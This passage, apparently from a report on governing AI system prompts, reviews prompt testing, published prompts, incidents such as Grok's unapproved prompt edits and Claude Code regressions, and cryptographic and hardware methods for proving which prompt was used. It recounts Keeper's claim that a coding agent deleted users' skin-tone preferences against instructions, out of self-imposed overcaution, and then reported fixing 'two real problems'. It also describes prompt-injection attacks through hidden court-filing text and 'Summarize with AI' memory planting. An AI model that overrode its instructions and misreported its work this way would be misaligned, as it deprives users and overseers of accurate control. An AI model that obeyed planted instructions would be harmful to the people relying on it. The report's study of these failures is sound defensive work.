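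Removing one line at a time from a prompt can show which lines the decisions depend on, but it takes many requests to the model. Testing one version on 400 cases, with five runs of each, takes 2,000 requests, so testing every single-line removal from a 40-line prompt takes 80,000. If two lines both state the expenses rule, though, deleting either one may change nothing, and an editor might conclude that neither is needed. Testing every pair would reveal the overlap, but 40 lines make 780 pairs, which would take 1.56 million requests.

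The number of combinations also limits tests of whether one part of a prompt interferes with another. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent with more than 10,000 add-on sets of instructions written by users. These form about 50 million pairs, so the paper recommends testing a sample and concentrating on pairs that seem likely to interfere. None of the systems its researchers examined ran regression tests of this kind.

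*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends starting a staged release by sending 5 to 10 per cent of traffic to the new prompt and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. This may suit a busy website, but at the benefits office it would cover only 30 to 60 applications in two days, perhaps one to three of them from self-employed people. The office would learn almost nothing about how the new prompt handles self-employed applicants, while making real decisions with a prompt it did not yet trust. A safer option is to run the new prompt on every incoming file for several weeks and record its recommendations, but show caseworkers only the old prompt's recommendations.

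The office also has to monitor refusals in the right group. If the shortened prompt wrongly refuses 15 per cent of self-employed applicants, the office's overall refusal rate rises by only 0.75 percentage points, which could look like ordinary fluctuation. The paper on generic improvements suggests tracking user satisfaction, but an applicant who takes a wrong refusal as final may never complain.

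*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed one application through four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. An automated check approved 36 of 38 test runs and flagged the other two for rollback because too few answers came with supporting evidence. No approved version later triggered a rollback. This is encouraging, but the same check was used to assess the later runs, so any fault it could not detect would not have counted. The study also did not compare these releases with any made without the check.

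### What AI companies publish

Some AI companies publish prompts, but only 32 of the 1,309 system prompts in *Who Controls the Conversation?* came from official sources. Of those, 17 were Microsoft templates for customers to adapt, nine were Anthropic's and four were xAI's. The other two came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the only official source that uses AI rather than sells it. Members of the public had written, extracted or leaked most of the collection.

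Anthropic maintains an archive of the system prompts for its Claude chat products since July 2024, which allows versions to be compared over time. In April 2026, Willison turned the archive into a series of dated files and used them to write notes on what had changed between two versions of Claude Opus. *Who Controls the Conversation?* used the archive to trace a policy change. An earlier prompt permitted some creative writing on sexual or violent themes, while one from a few months later ruled out graphic content of this kind.

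The archive covers chat products. A benefits office that builds on Claude writes its own system prompt, and only the office or its vendor can publish it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a separate prompt, which Willison obtained in October 2025 by intercepting what the program sent. To reconstruct a whole request, an outsider would also need the tool definitions and whatever the software filled in, such as the date or details about the user.

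xAI has posted prompts for its chatbot Grok in a public GitHub repository, where each edit has a date. In one week of July 2025, the company deleted a line about politically incorrect claims and then added a similar one three days later. At least one of the files is a template with gaps, so readers can see where a value goes but not what it was in a given conversation.

OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex, its coding agent. In April 2026 these included a warning not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. The published files also include text that the program inserts later in a session, for example to keep the agent working towards a goal. The files do not cover ChatGPT. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison got its prompt by asking the model for it.

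The Codex files also don't document what OpenAI adds when businesses use its models through the programming interface. One user extracted what appeared to be GPT-5's hidden prompt, including a default length setting of 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the text, although he got the same figure when he asked GPT-5. If the text was accurate, an office using the model to explain its refusals could have received shorter explanations without asking for them.

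### Whether the published prompt is the one in use

In July 2025 users had good reason to think that the prompts in xAI's public repository did not match those in production. Grok had posted antisemitic messages, and on 10 July Willison guessed that two lines in the published prompt were responsible. Grok's own account later attributed the messages to different instructions, including one that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reported that this sentence did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts.

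The evidence for a mismatch is strong because it comes from xAI's own explanation and its own public repository. If the explanation was accurate, at least one instruction in use was missing from the repository, and an expert who relied on the repository had suspected the wrong lines. The evidence does not show that xAI hid the text on purpose. Willison blamed a manual publishing process and suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

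A much weaker claim from the same week came from a user who reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this as a sign of secrecy, then added that it might be a display fault. Another screenshot seemed to show the prompt, but the model might have found the ordinary Grok prompt by searching the web, and Willison concluded that outsiders could not tell.

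Outsiders can partly check which prompt a system uses. They can ask the model for its prompt several times, as Willison did with study mode, and identical answers make it less likely that the text is made up. They can also intercept the text that a program on their own computer sends, or read the program's source code if it is public. These two methods work for Codex and similar tools, but they don't show anything the provider adds after the text arrives. None of these checks helps an applicant whose file goes through a benefits office's own server. She would have to trust the office or rely on technical proof of the prompt in use.

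### The case for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* lists guarding against prompt injection, protecting proprietary methods and keeping users from getting around safety rules. In its survey of users, 73 per cent accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks and 57 per cent that it invites misuse. But 89 per cent wanted some transparency, though about a fifth of all respondents said it depended on the situation, some mentioning legal, medical or financial advice. Only 27 per cent wanted the full text, while 23 per cent preferred a summary. Most respondents used AI regularly, so people who apply for benefits might answer differently.

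Prompts are also hard to keep secret. The researchers used public collections of extracted prompts, the most popular of which had 65,900 stars on GitHub, a measure of user interest. A determined fraudster may therefore find a prompt that an ordinary applicant never sees.

Whether a benefits office should publish a line of its prompt depends on what the line says. The rule that profit means income after business expenses should be public anyway, and an applicant who knows it can fill in her form correctly. A line that lists the signs of a forged payslip would help forgers, so the office could reasonably show it only to auditors. The office could still publish the dates on which it changed its prompt. In the survey, 55 per cent of users wanted information when a system is updated. The dates would let the taxi driver see that the office had changed its instructions shortly before it refused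 her, even if she never read the prompt.

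## Incidents in which prompts or settings were wrongly changed

A published list of dates helps the taxi driver only if it covers every change, including those that nobody approved. Since 2025, companies, courts and security researchers have described several unapproved changes, or attempts at them, in working systems, as well as changes that a company approved and later regretted.

### Three changes to Grok in 2025

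Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, its system prompt contained a new instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. X users found the instruction in the prompt, which xAI had left open to them, and posted it. According to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

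Babuschkin said xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, though it is unclear how long it had been live. He argued that the episode showed the system "working as it should". Open prompts helped users find the line, but only after it had affected Grok's answers. Requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped it, because its purpose was obvious to anyone who read it.

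At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an xAI employee bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes and changed Grok's prompt so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC got similar replies when it tried, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

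Users noticed first, as they had in February. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reported that Grok was behaving normally by the next day. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reported that xAI had restored the previous version of the prompt.

xAI admitted in its statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It did not name the employee, publish the added text or explain how the employee had avoided the review. Grok's answers about its instructions conflicted. Its answer to CNBC was that it was not programmed to promote the claim, but its answer to other users was that its prompt required it to accept the claim as real. xAI also blamed the unauthorised change for a reply that cast doubt on whether the Nazis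 had killed six million Jews. Without the added text, outsiders cannot check whether one edit explains both that reply and the replies about South Africa.

To stop employees from skipping prompt reviews, xAI needed software that refuses to load any prompt without a recorded approval, such as an approver's digital signature. The company promised extra checks on employees' changes, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and a public repository of its prompts on GitHub.

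Grok's antisemitic messages of July 2025 had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated software that runs before the model receives a request. According to xAI's statement, the update unintentionally added old instructions to Grok's input. *Groks instructies*, which reproduces the statement at length, lists eleven of these instructions. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the update.

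Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI's engineers tested different parts of the added text to find the cause and identified three lines. One was the line about not being afraid to offend people. The other two look harmless. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the other told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread. A reviewer who would have rejected the February line at a glance could easily have approved the two harmless-looking lines. xAI published no figures from its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

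xAI said that it noticed the messages on the morning of 8 July, which means that Grok went on replying for at least three hours after that. The company then deleted the old instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had triggered the messages. It said that it normally tests Grok's prompt before a release, but did not explain why those tests had missed the problem.

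Checking the approved prompt file would not reveal this kind of fault, because the file itself may be intact. The company has to compare the approved version with all the standing instructions that reach the model. At the benefits office, forgotten code could likewise bring back last year's income limit, and the head of policy would still see the right limit in the prompt she had approved.

### Approved changes to Claude Code

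Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three deliberate changes the company made to Claude Code in March and April 2026, each of which made the product worse for some users.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. The company announced the change inside the program and let users choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

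On 26 March the company released an update meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model increasingly lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Users found that the agent repeated itself and forgot things. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. They fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after the update.

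In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

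A drop of that size is hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of programming tasks with the old prompt and 67 per cent with the new one. If testers try each prompt on 400 tasks, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the scores by about 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the real drop. With 1,900 tasks for each prompt, the typical shift falls to about 1.5 points, half the real drop, which makes the drop easier to detect. But more tasks help only if the new line affects performance on them. Anthropic found the drop after it broadened its tests.

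The length limit had prompt integrity throughout, so a signature or an approval record would have revealed nothing about the damage.

At least one of the three changes was live on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to point to a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product initially reproduced the problems. One reason, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), was that employees were using different versions of the program from customers.

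Some users had their own records. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had become more likely to start editing before it had studied the problem. InfoQ noted that her findings closely fit the three causes, although Anthropic's account does not verify all of her findings. An applicant for benefits has no similar collection of earlier decisions to compare with the decision in her own case.

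There was dispute over whether Anthropic fully removed the length limit. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had confirmed that the prompt still contained instructions to keep answers short after the announced reversal. However, the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not from the withdrawn line, so they may have belonged to other instructions. A dated public copy of Claude Code's prompt could have shown whether the limit was still there.

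Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly on each model and to continue measuring the effect of single lines. Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. Changes that might make the agent less capable will go through a trial period and a gradual release. Several of these steps are also recommended for prompt changes in general. The length limit is a good argument for testing single lines before a release, because the test that revealed its effect after the complaints could have done so earlier.

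Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits. Customers who had accepted poorer code during those weeks still had to find and fix it themselves.

### Keeper's claim about a coding agent

An AI coding agent can change a decision rule as part of its work. Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper, claimed in November 2026 that Claude had done this to his company's code. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) set out his timeline.

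Keeper was building a model of which people its members find attractive. According to Kozloski, the company's machine-learning lead instructed Claude on 20 October to keep every stated preference about looks unless it reduced accuracy. Within about an hour and a half, helper agents working for Claude had excluded ethnicity and then skin tone. On 22 October Claude told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, one agent recommended that a human decide, but another deleted the preferences. Claude then reported that it had fixed "two real problems".

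Keeper calculated that about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes too.

This whole account comes from one party. An engineer at Keeper assembled the timeline from Claude's logs, staff messages and the code history, and Google's model Gemini 4 Neon summarised it. Kozloski had asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. That is a leading request, and the experiment on return predictability showed that a sentence about what to expect can change an AI agent's conclusions.

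Kozloski published four redacted exhibits. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, one was a code change that made skin tone a protected field and listed Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author. If genuine, this exhibit is fair evidence that the rule entered Keeper's code, but it does not show that Claude meant harm or that nobody at Keeper had accepted the change. Kozloski offered to show his evidence to independent researchers in a live screen share. He had not released the logs behind a separate claim that Claude had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

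Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude to sabotage work. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, wrote that some of the reports resembled "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it set for itself during a long task. His explanation makes the outline of Keeper's story more plausible but does not confirm its dates or figures.

If the timeline is right, a simple fixed test case would have exposed the rule in October by checking that a member who asks for blue eyes still has that preference after the update. The test has to come from someone who knows the intended rule. Kozloski's exhibits included a software test in which the preference for light skin and blue eyes disappears. Such a test can confirm that the code follows the new rule, but not that anyone wanted that rule. In late November, about five weeks after the deletion, Keeper said it was starting to restore the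 preferences.

### The weakness in McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal AI platform called Lilli. On 9 March 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that develops automated security tests, published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall claimed that its AI agent had gained full access to Lilli's database without a login. The database also held the system prompts, and the agent could write to it as well as read it. An intruder could therefore have rewritten the prompts without releasing any new software. CodeWall did not claim to have changed any prompts.

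The number of prompts involved is less certain than later reports suggest. CodeWall counted "95 configs across 12 model types" under a heading that covers both system prompts and model settings. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) and a security director quoted by The Stack both described these as 95 writable system prompts.

McKinsey confirmed in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) that a researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability, and said that it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said that, with the help of an outside forensics firm, it had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement did not mention the prompts, and a finding that nobody took client data does not show whether anybody edited a prompt. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's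 own tools and outside testers had missed the weakness for more than two years.

McKinsey's reply therefore establishes that there was a vulnerability, but not that CodeWall could change prompts. Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the post before publication. If so, they could have objected to the claim about prompts, but that is weaker evidence than a confirmation. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, an outside commentary, judged the vulnerability credible. It also noted that CodeWall had published no screenshots or other proof of its figures, and had not clearly distinguished the data it could reach from the data it had read.

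CodeWall also claimed that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The commentary called this too absolute, because some organisations record every change to a database and keep earlier versions of their settings. An organisation can also store the approved prompts separately and have software compare them with the live ones every few minutes. An intruder would then have to alter both copies to stay hidden.

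An organisation would need to do more than restore an altered prompt. In the Wharton article, Jon Iwry recommends asking after a breach whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether the organisation needs to recheck the model's outputs. For Lilli, that could mean reviewing advice that consultants had already passed to clients.

### Instructions hidden in links and documents

Outsiders can use prompt injection to influence a model without breaking into anything. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a reader clicks the button for a summary, it also gives their AI assistant a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source. Some assistants keep such notes between conversations. A saved note then works much like an extra line in the system prompt, although neither the user nor their employer wrote it.

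Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links from email traffic. The prompts came from 31 legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health.

The count covers attempts. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. It did not estimate how many people had clicked or how many recommendations had changed. It illustrated the danger with a hypothetical finance director who asks an assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant strongly favours one because of a button the director clicked weeks earlier and has forgotten.

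An investigator who checked only the employer's prompt would find nothing wrong in such a case. The investigator would also need a record of the assistant's memory on the day of the recommendation. Users can view and delete saved memories, but the company may have signed a contract with the supplier by the time they do. If the assistant asked before saving a note from a link, the user could refuse it.

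Matthew Elliott, a Connecticut litigant representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion on 24 July 2026 with tiny white text on a white background. He used it to instruct any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with him and help overturn an earlier ruling. A court worker noticed odd spacing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*.

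Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and the judge rejected the motion after reading a printed copy. He acknowledged using AI-assisted tools to prepare his later decision on sanctions, according to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*. In that decision, on 6 August, he barred Elliott from filing electronically. He reasoned, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, that hidden instructions are an attempt to influence a decision through a channel that the other side cannot see or answer, and that the attempt is wrong even if it fails.

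Elliott told the court that he had been auditing its AI systems. According to Techdirt's *prompt injection* page, he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings, because some orders contained only the word "DENIED". The defence was weak, because his text asked for a favourable result and he hid more messages after the court challenged him. Still, his complaint about one-word orders resembles that of an applicant who is refused without reasons.

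The hidden text might have failed even if an AI tool had read it. The news site 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to rule. According to The Insider, ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. A single test is weak evidence, however, and Techdirt reported that when lawyers tried similar tricks on several models, some did not flag them.

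In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, caught two lawyers who had hidden an instruction asking the court's AI not to challenge the attached documents. The court's AI system, Galileu, flagged the passage before the model processed it, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* (2026). The court fined the lawyers 10 per cent of the amount in dispute, or about $16,000.

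The benefits office could make a similar check by comparing the text its software extracts from a payslip with the text a person can see on the page. This would catch white lettering but not a visible instruction, which the template still has to mark off as untrusted.

### Changes that nobody notices

We cannot tell from these cases how often prompts are wrong without anyone noticing. Ten known incidents could mean 20 harmful changes if people noticed half of them, or 1,000 if they noticed one in a hundred. The known cases were also unusually easy to notice. Thousands of strangers could read Grok's replies, and a digression about South Africa in an answer about HBO looks wrong to anyone. Programmers who used Claude Code every day could compare it with the week before. But the taxi driver receives only one letter with a plausible refusal, and has no reason to suspect that the office's instructions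 have changed.

Companies also decide how much to disclose. Anthropic quoted the line it withdrew, whereas xAI did not publish the text of the May change. The recorded durations probably understate how long such changes usually last, because a harmful change that is still live has no end date and does not appear in any account.

An organisation can measure how often it runs unapproved instructions. Suppose the benefits office logs all the standing instructions it sends to the model. An auditor picks 50 days at random from the past year and compares the logged text with the version approved for each day. If unapproved text had been live on 6 per cent of days, the chance that all 50 would match is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 per cent, so a clean result is good evidence that the true share is below 6 per cent. The same audit would not have flagged Claude Code's length limit, because Anthropic had approved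 it. To find harmful instructions that were approved, the office has to test decisions against known answers.

The table compares the incidents. The last column gives the control that seems most likely to have caught each one, though in most cases nobody has tested whether it would have.

| Case | What changed | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Repair | Likely control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
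| Grok, February 2025 | An employee added a line without asking anyone | Users of X | Unclear | xAI removed the line | Approval by a second person |
| Grok, May 2025 | An employee bypassed the review | Users of X | Until the next day | xAI restored the old prompt | Software that loads only approved prompts |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update added old instructions | xAI, by its own account | 16 hours | xAI switched off replies and deleted the text | Comparing all standing instructions with the approved version |
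| Claude Code, reasoning effort | Anthropic lowered a default | Users | 34 days | Anthropic raised it again | Gradual release with close attention to complaints |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | An approved update contained a bug | Users | 15 days | Anthropic fixed the bug | Tests of resumed sessions in the public version |
| Claude Code, length limit | Anthropic added a line to the prompt | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days | Anthropic removed the line | Broader tests of single lines before release |
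| Keeper, by its own account | A coding agent added a rule | Another AI model, at the CEO's request | About five weeks | Keeper began to restore the preferences | Fixed cases with known answers |
| Lilli | No known change, but CodeWall claimed that prompts were open to rewriting | CodeWall | More than two years, according to CodeWall's founder | McKinsey fixed the vulnerability | Regular comparison with a separate approved copy |
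| Recommendation poisoning | Companies tried to plant notes in assistants' memory | Microsoft | Until the user deletes the note | The user deletes the note | Asking the user before saving |
| Connecticut filings | A litigant hid instructions in documents | A court worker | No effect, as the court's review did not use AI | The judge barred electronic filing | Comparing extracted text with the visible page |

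## Methods for proving which prompt and model were used

Several of the controls that might have caught these incidents rely on comparing the live prompt with an approved copy. The organisation makes that comparison on its own computers, so an applicant such as the taxi driver has to trust the result it reports. Cryptography, special hardware and statistics can each reduce how much she has to trust the organisation.

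### Fixing a rule in advance

*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, sets out the basic idea that a decision maker can fix a rule before using it, keep it secret if there is good reason to, and later prove that it applied the same rule to everyone. A 2016 summary with the same title calls this goal procedural regularity, meaning that the decision maker applies a pre-announced rule consistently in all cases.

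The main tool is a commitment, a published value that fixes a text without revealing it. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, give a common recipe, c = Hash(m‖r), where m is the text, r is a random value, and the bars mean that one follows the other. The benefits office could use it like this:

1. The head of policy approves the prompt. Software draws a long random number r and computes c from the prompt and r.
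2. The office publishes c, with the date, in a place it cannot quietly edit, such as an official gazette. It keeps the prompt and r private.
3. Every decision letter carries c, so applicants can compare their letters with each other and with the gazette.
4. When someone complains, the office gives the prompt and r to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If the result equals c, this is the text that the office fixed on that date.

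The random number r prevents guessing. Suppose a fraudster has the whole prompt except the income limit, and knows that the limit is a whole number of euros below 10,000. Without r, he could hash every possible version in under a second and see which one matched. A 256-bit random number leaves far too many combinations to try. The hash also makes it hard for the office to substitute another prompt later, because with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second prompt that produces the same c.

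Opening the commitment proves that the office had fixed this text by the date of publication and that it committed to the same text in every letter that carries c. It does not prove that the office's software sent the text to the model, because the office could print c on the driver's letter while running the shortened prompt.

For rules written as code, Kroll and his co-authors close this gap with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets a checker confirm a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it. Here the statement would be that the rule behind c, applied to this applicant's file, gives "refuse". *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk, describes audit logs built from commitments and such proofs, which anyone can check to confirm immediately that all decisions followed the same policy. According to the abstract of another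 talk, *Accountable Algorithms*, the method works even when part or all of the policy stays secret.

### What a prompt leaves unproved

If the office proves that it ran the same code on every file, it also proves that two applicants with identical figures got the same result. Proving that it used the same prompt does not show this, because the outcome also depends on the model and its billions of internal numbers, called weights. To fix the whole decision rule, the office would have to commit not only to the prompt but also to the model's weights, the sampling settings, any retrieved passages and the code that turns the model's answer into an outcome.

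It would have to fix the random draws as well. Suppose the model gives the driver's file a 60 per cent chance of "refuse" and a 40 per cent chance of "refer". Staff who wanted to refuse her could run the file up to three times, stopping at the first "refuse", and would have about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting one. The run they kept would be a genuine result of the committed prompt and model. The office can prevent this by calculating the random numbers from the case number and a value that an outside body publishes each morning, after the office has committed to that day's files.

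Even a commitment to all of this would prove only that a certain model, given a certain text and settings, produced "refuse" for the driver, not that "refuse" follows from the sentence about expenses. The model might apply that sentence to her but overlook it when processing the longer file of another driver with the same accounts. Both decisions would have valid proofs, even though the office had in effect applied different rules to the two drivers.

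Researchers have proposed four kinds of evidence that could link a prompt or a model to a particular answer.

| Kind of evidence | What it connects | Whom one must trust | Does it cover the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records | The request sent and the answer returned | The company that signs | Yes, but not instructions the provider adds out of sight |
| Trusted hardware | Software, model, input and answer | The chip maker and whoever inspected the software | Yes, if the software hashes everything the model receives |
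| Proof of computation | A published commitment to the model and the model's calculations | The auditor and the proof system | Researchers have tested it only on models |
| Statistical tests from outside | Nothing directly; the tester infers the source from the answers | Whoever holds the reference model or secret key | Some tests do, but most cover only the model |

### Signed records

Many organisations reach a model through other companies' servers. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services in 187 research papers, and 45.83 per cent of the endpoints they evaluated failed a test of the model's identity.

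Guan proposes an addition to the programming interfaces that these services use. The benefits office's software would send its request with a fresh random number and a field that asks for an attestation. The provider's server puts the request into a standard form, so that spacing and field order do not matter, and hashes it together with the random number. It also hashes the answer, and signs the two hashes with its private key. The office's software recomputes both hashes and checks the signature. If someone has altered a word of the prompt or the answer in transit, the hashes will not match. The office can also mark the attestation as required, and a server that cannot sign should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

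The office's system prompt is part of the request, so the signature can cover it. If a vendor between the office and the provider adds a line to the prompt, it has to sign a receipt that links the hash of the original request to the hash of the changed one. The receipt shows that the vendor made a change, but not whether the change was sensible. The office can also choose which fields to protect. For example, it might let the vendor add a tracking number but list temperature as a field it left empty, so a vendor that secretly set the temperature would cause a mismatch.

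AEX does not prove which weights the provider used or that it added no hidden prompt, as Guan acknowledges. When OpenAI inserts a date into GPT-5's input, it would still sign the request as the office sent it, without the date. A dishonest provider could also sign a false record. The driver benefits only if the provider signs, because a record signed by the office alone would still require her to trust the office.

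Checking a record took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario, and all 100 measured runs passed. The prototype also passed 60 automated tests, some of which used altered or cut-off answers. Everything ran on one machine with a simulator in place of a language model, so these results show that the scheme works as designed but are weak evidence of how it would perform in a busy service. Guan gives no statistical error rate because a hash either matches or does not.

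### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read or change. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hash with that of software they have inspected.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use such environments to test AI models when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. Each encrypts their material for the sealed environment, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record that binds hashes of the model, test code and questions to the score. When a user later sends a prompt, a sealed environment first checks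 that it has loaded the audited model. It then returns the answer with a second signed record that binds together the model, prompt, answer and audit score.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in compressed form on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost with the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's summary gives the increase as 21.7 times, but its price table shows that this figure compares ordinary processors with graphics processors and leaves out the added cost of the enclave. Speed fell from 202 tokens a second to 1.84, so a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of as little as five times on graphics processors that support sealed computing.

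*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) used such a graphics processor, NVIDIA's H100, with Intel's sealed environment. KNOX is a prototype of a regulatory sandbox, an isolated setting in which regulators can observe an AI system before it goes on the market. It signs hashes of the weights, the input and the output for each call to a model, and records every action an AI agent attempts. The signing and recording added less than 1 per cent to the running time, not counting the sealed environment itself, which added less than 7 per cent in earlier benchmarks. Most of the overhead in *Attestable Audits* therefore probably came from doing without a graphics processor.

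One component of KNOX closely resembles the benefits office. A model with a fixed prompt template reads a description of a planned transfer of personal data and returns "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". If the answer is "not applicable", the case goes to a human. The signed record covers the model's weights, the template, the case and the answer, so an auditor who has the template can check that it was used for each case.

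A single hash of the whole input would be less convenient for the benefits office, because every input contains a different applicant's file and so has a different hash. The office should hash its standing instructions separately from the applicant's file. The software must also compute that hash from the text that reaches the model, since a hash of the approved instructions would not have revealed the old instructions in Grok's input in July 2025.

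KNOX's guarantees hold only if Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware is secure. Duddu and colleagues exclude attackers who have physical access to the machine, and cite recent attacks that extracted secrets by intercepting the connection to its memory. This exclusion is serious for the benefits office, since the organisation with a motive to cheat may own the machine. Someone also has to inspect the attested program, because the hardware will still produce a valid signature if the program hashes the approved prompt and then sends the model a different one. KNOX has a similar but smaller gap, because its hardware signature covers the system's state at launch and does not by itself confirm that the software later installed the restrictions it had worked out for a particular task.

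At least one commercial system, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, is similar to these prototypes. It handles AI requests from Apple devices, and Schnabl and colleagues compare its published software with their own because outsiders can inspect both.

### Proof of computation and random checks

A mathematical proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider would commit to a model's weights and then prove, for each answer, that those weights produced it. Such proofs are slow. Existing systems also require whole-number arithmetic, but language models normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary slightly between runs. Guo and colleagues address these problems by allowing for small numerical differences and proving only a random sample of answers.

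The provider first publishes a hash of a full-precision version of the model. As the server generates an answer, it records the scores of the candidate words at each step and returns a commitment to those scores with the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The server then reruns the request on the full-precision model, forces it to choose the same words, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the correct ones.

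Rounding on an honest server produces very small differences. For Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 at 0.017 per cent of steps. That share rose to 1.7 per cent when the server used less precise arithmetic, and to 11 per cent when it substituted the much smaller 8B model.

The auditor can check a sample because anyone who cheats regularly is likely to cheat on some of the sampled requests. If a share f of requests deviates, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of detection is therefore

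1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With f at 1 per cent and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The formula does not depend on the total number of requests, so 300 checks give the same assurance for an office with 9,000 applications a month as for a provider with a billion requests.

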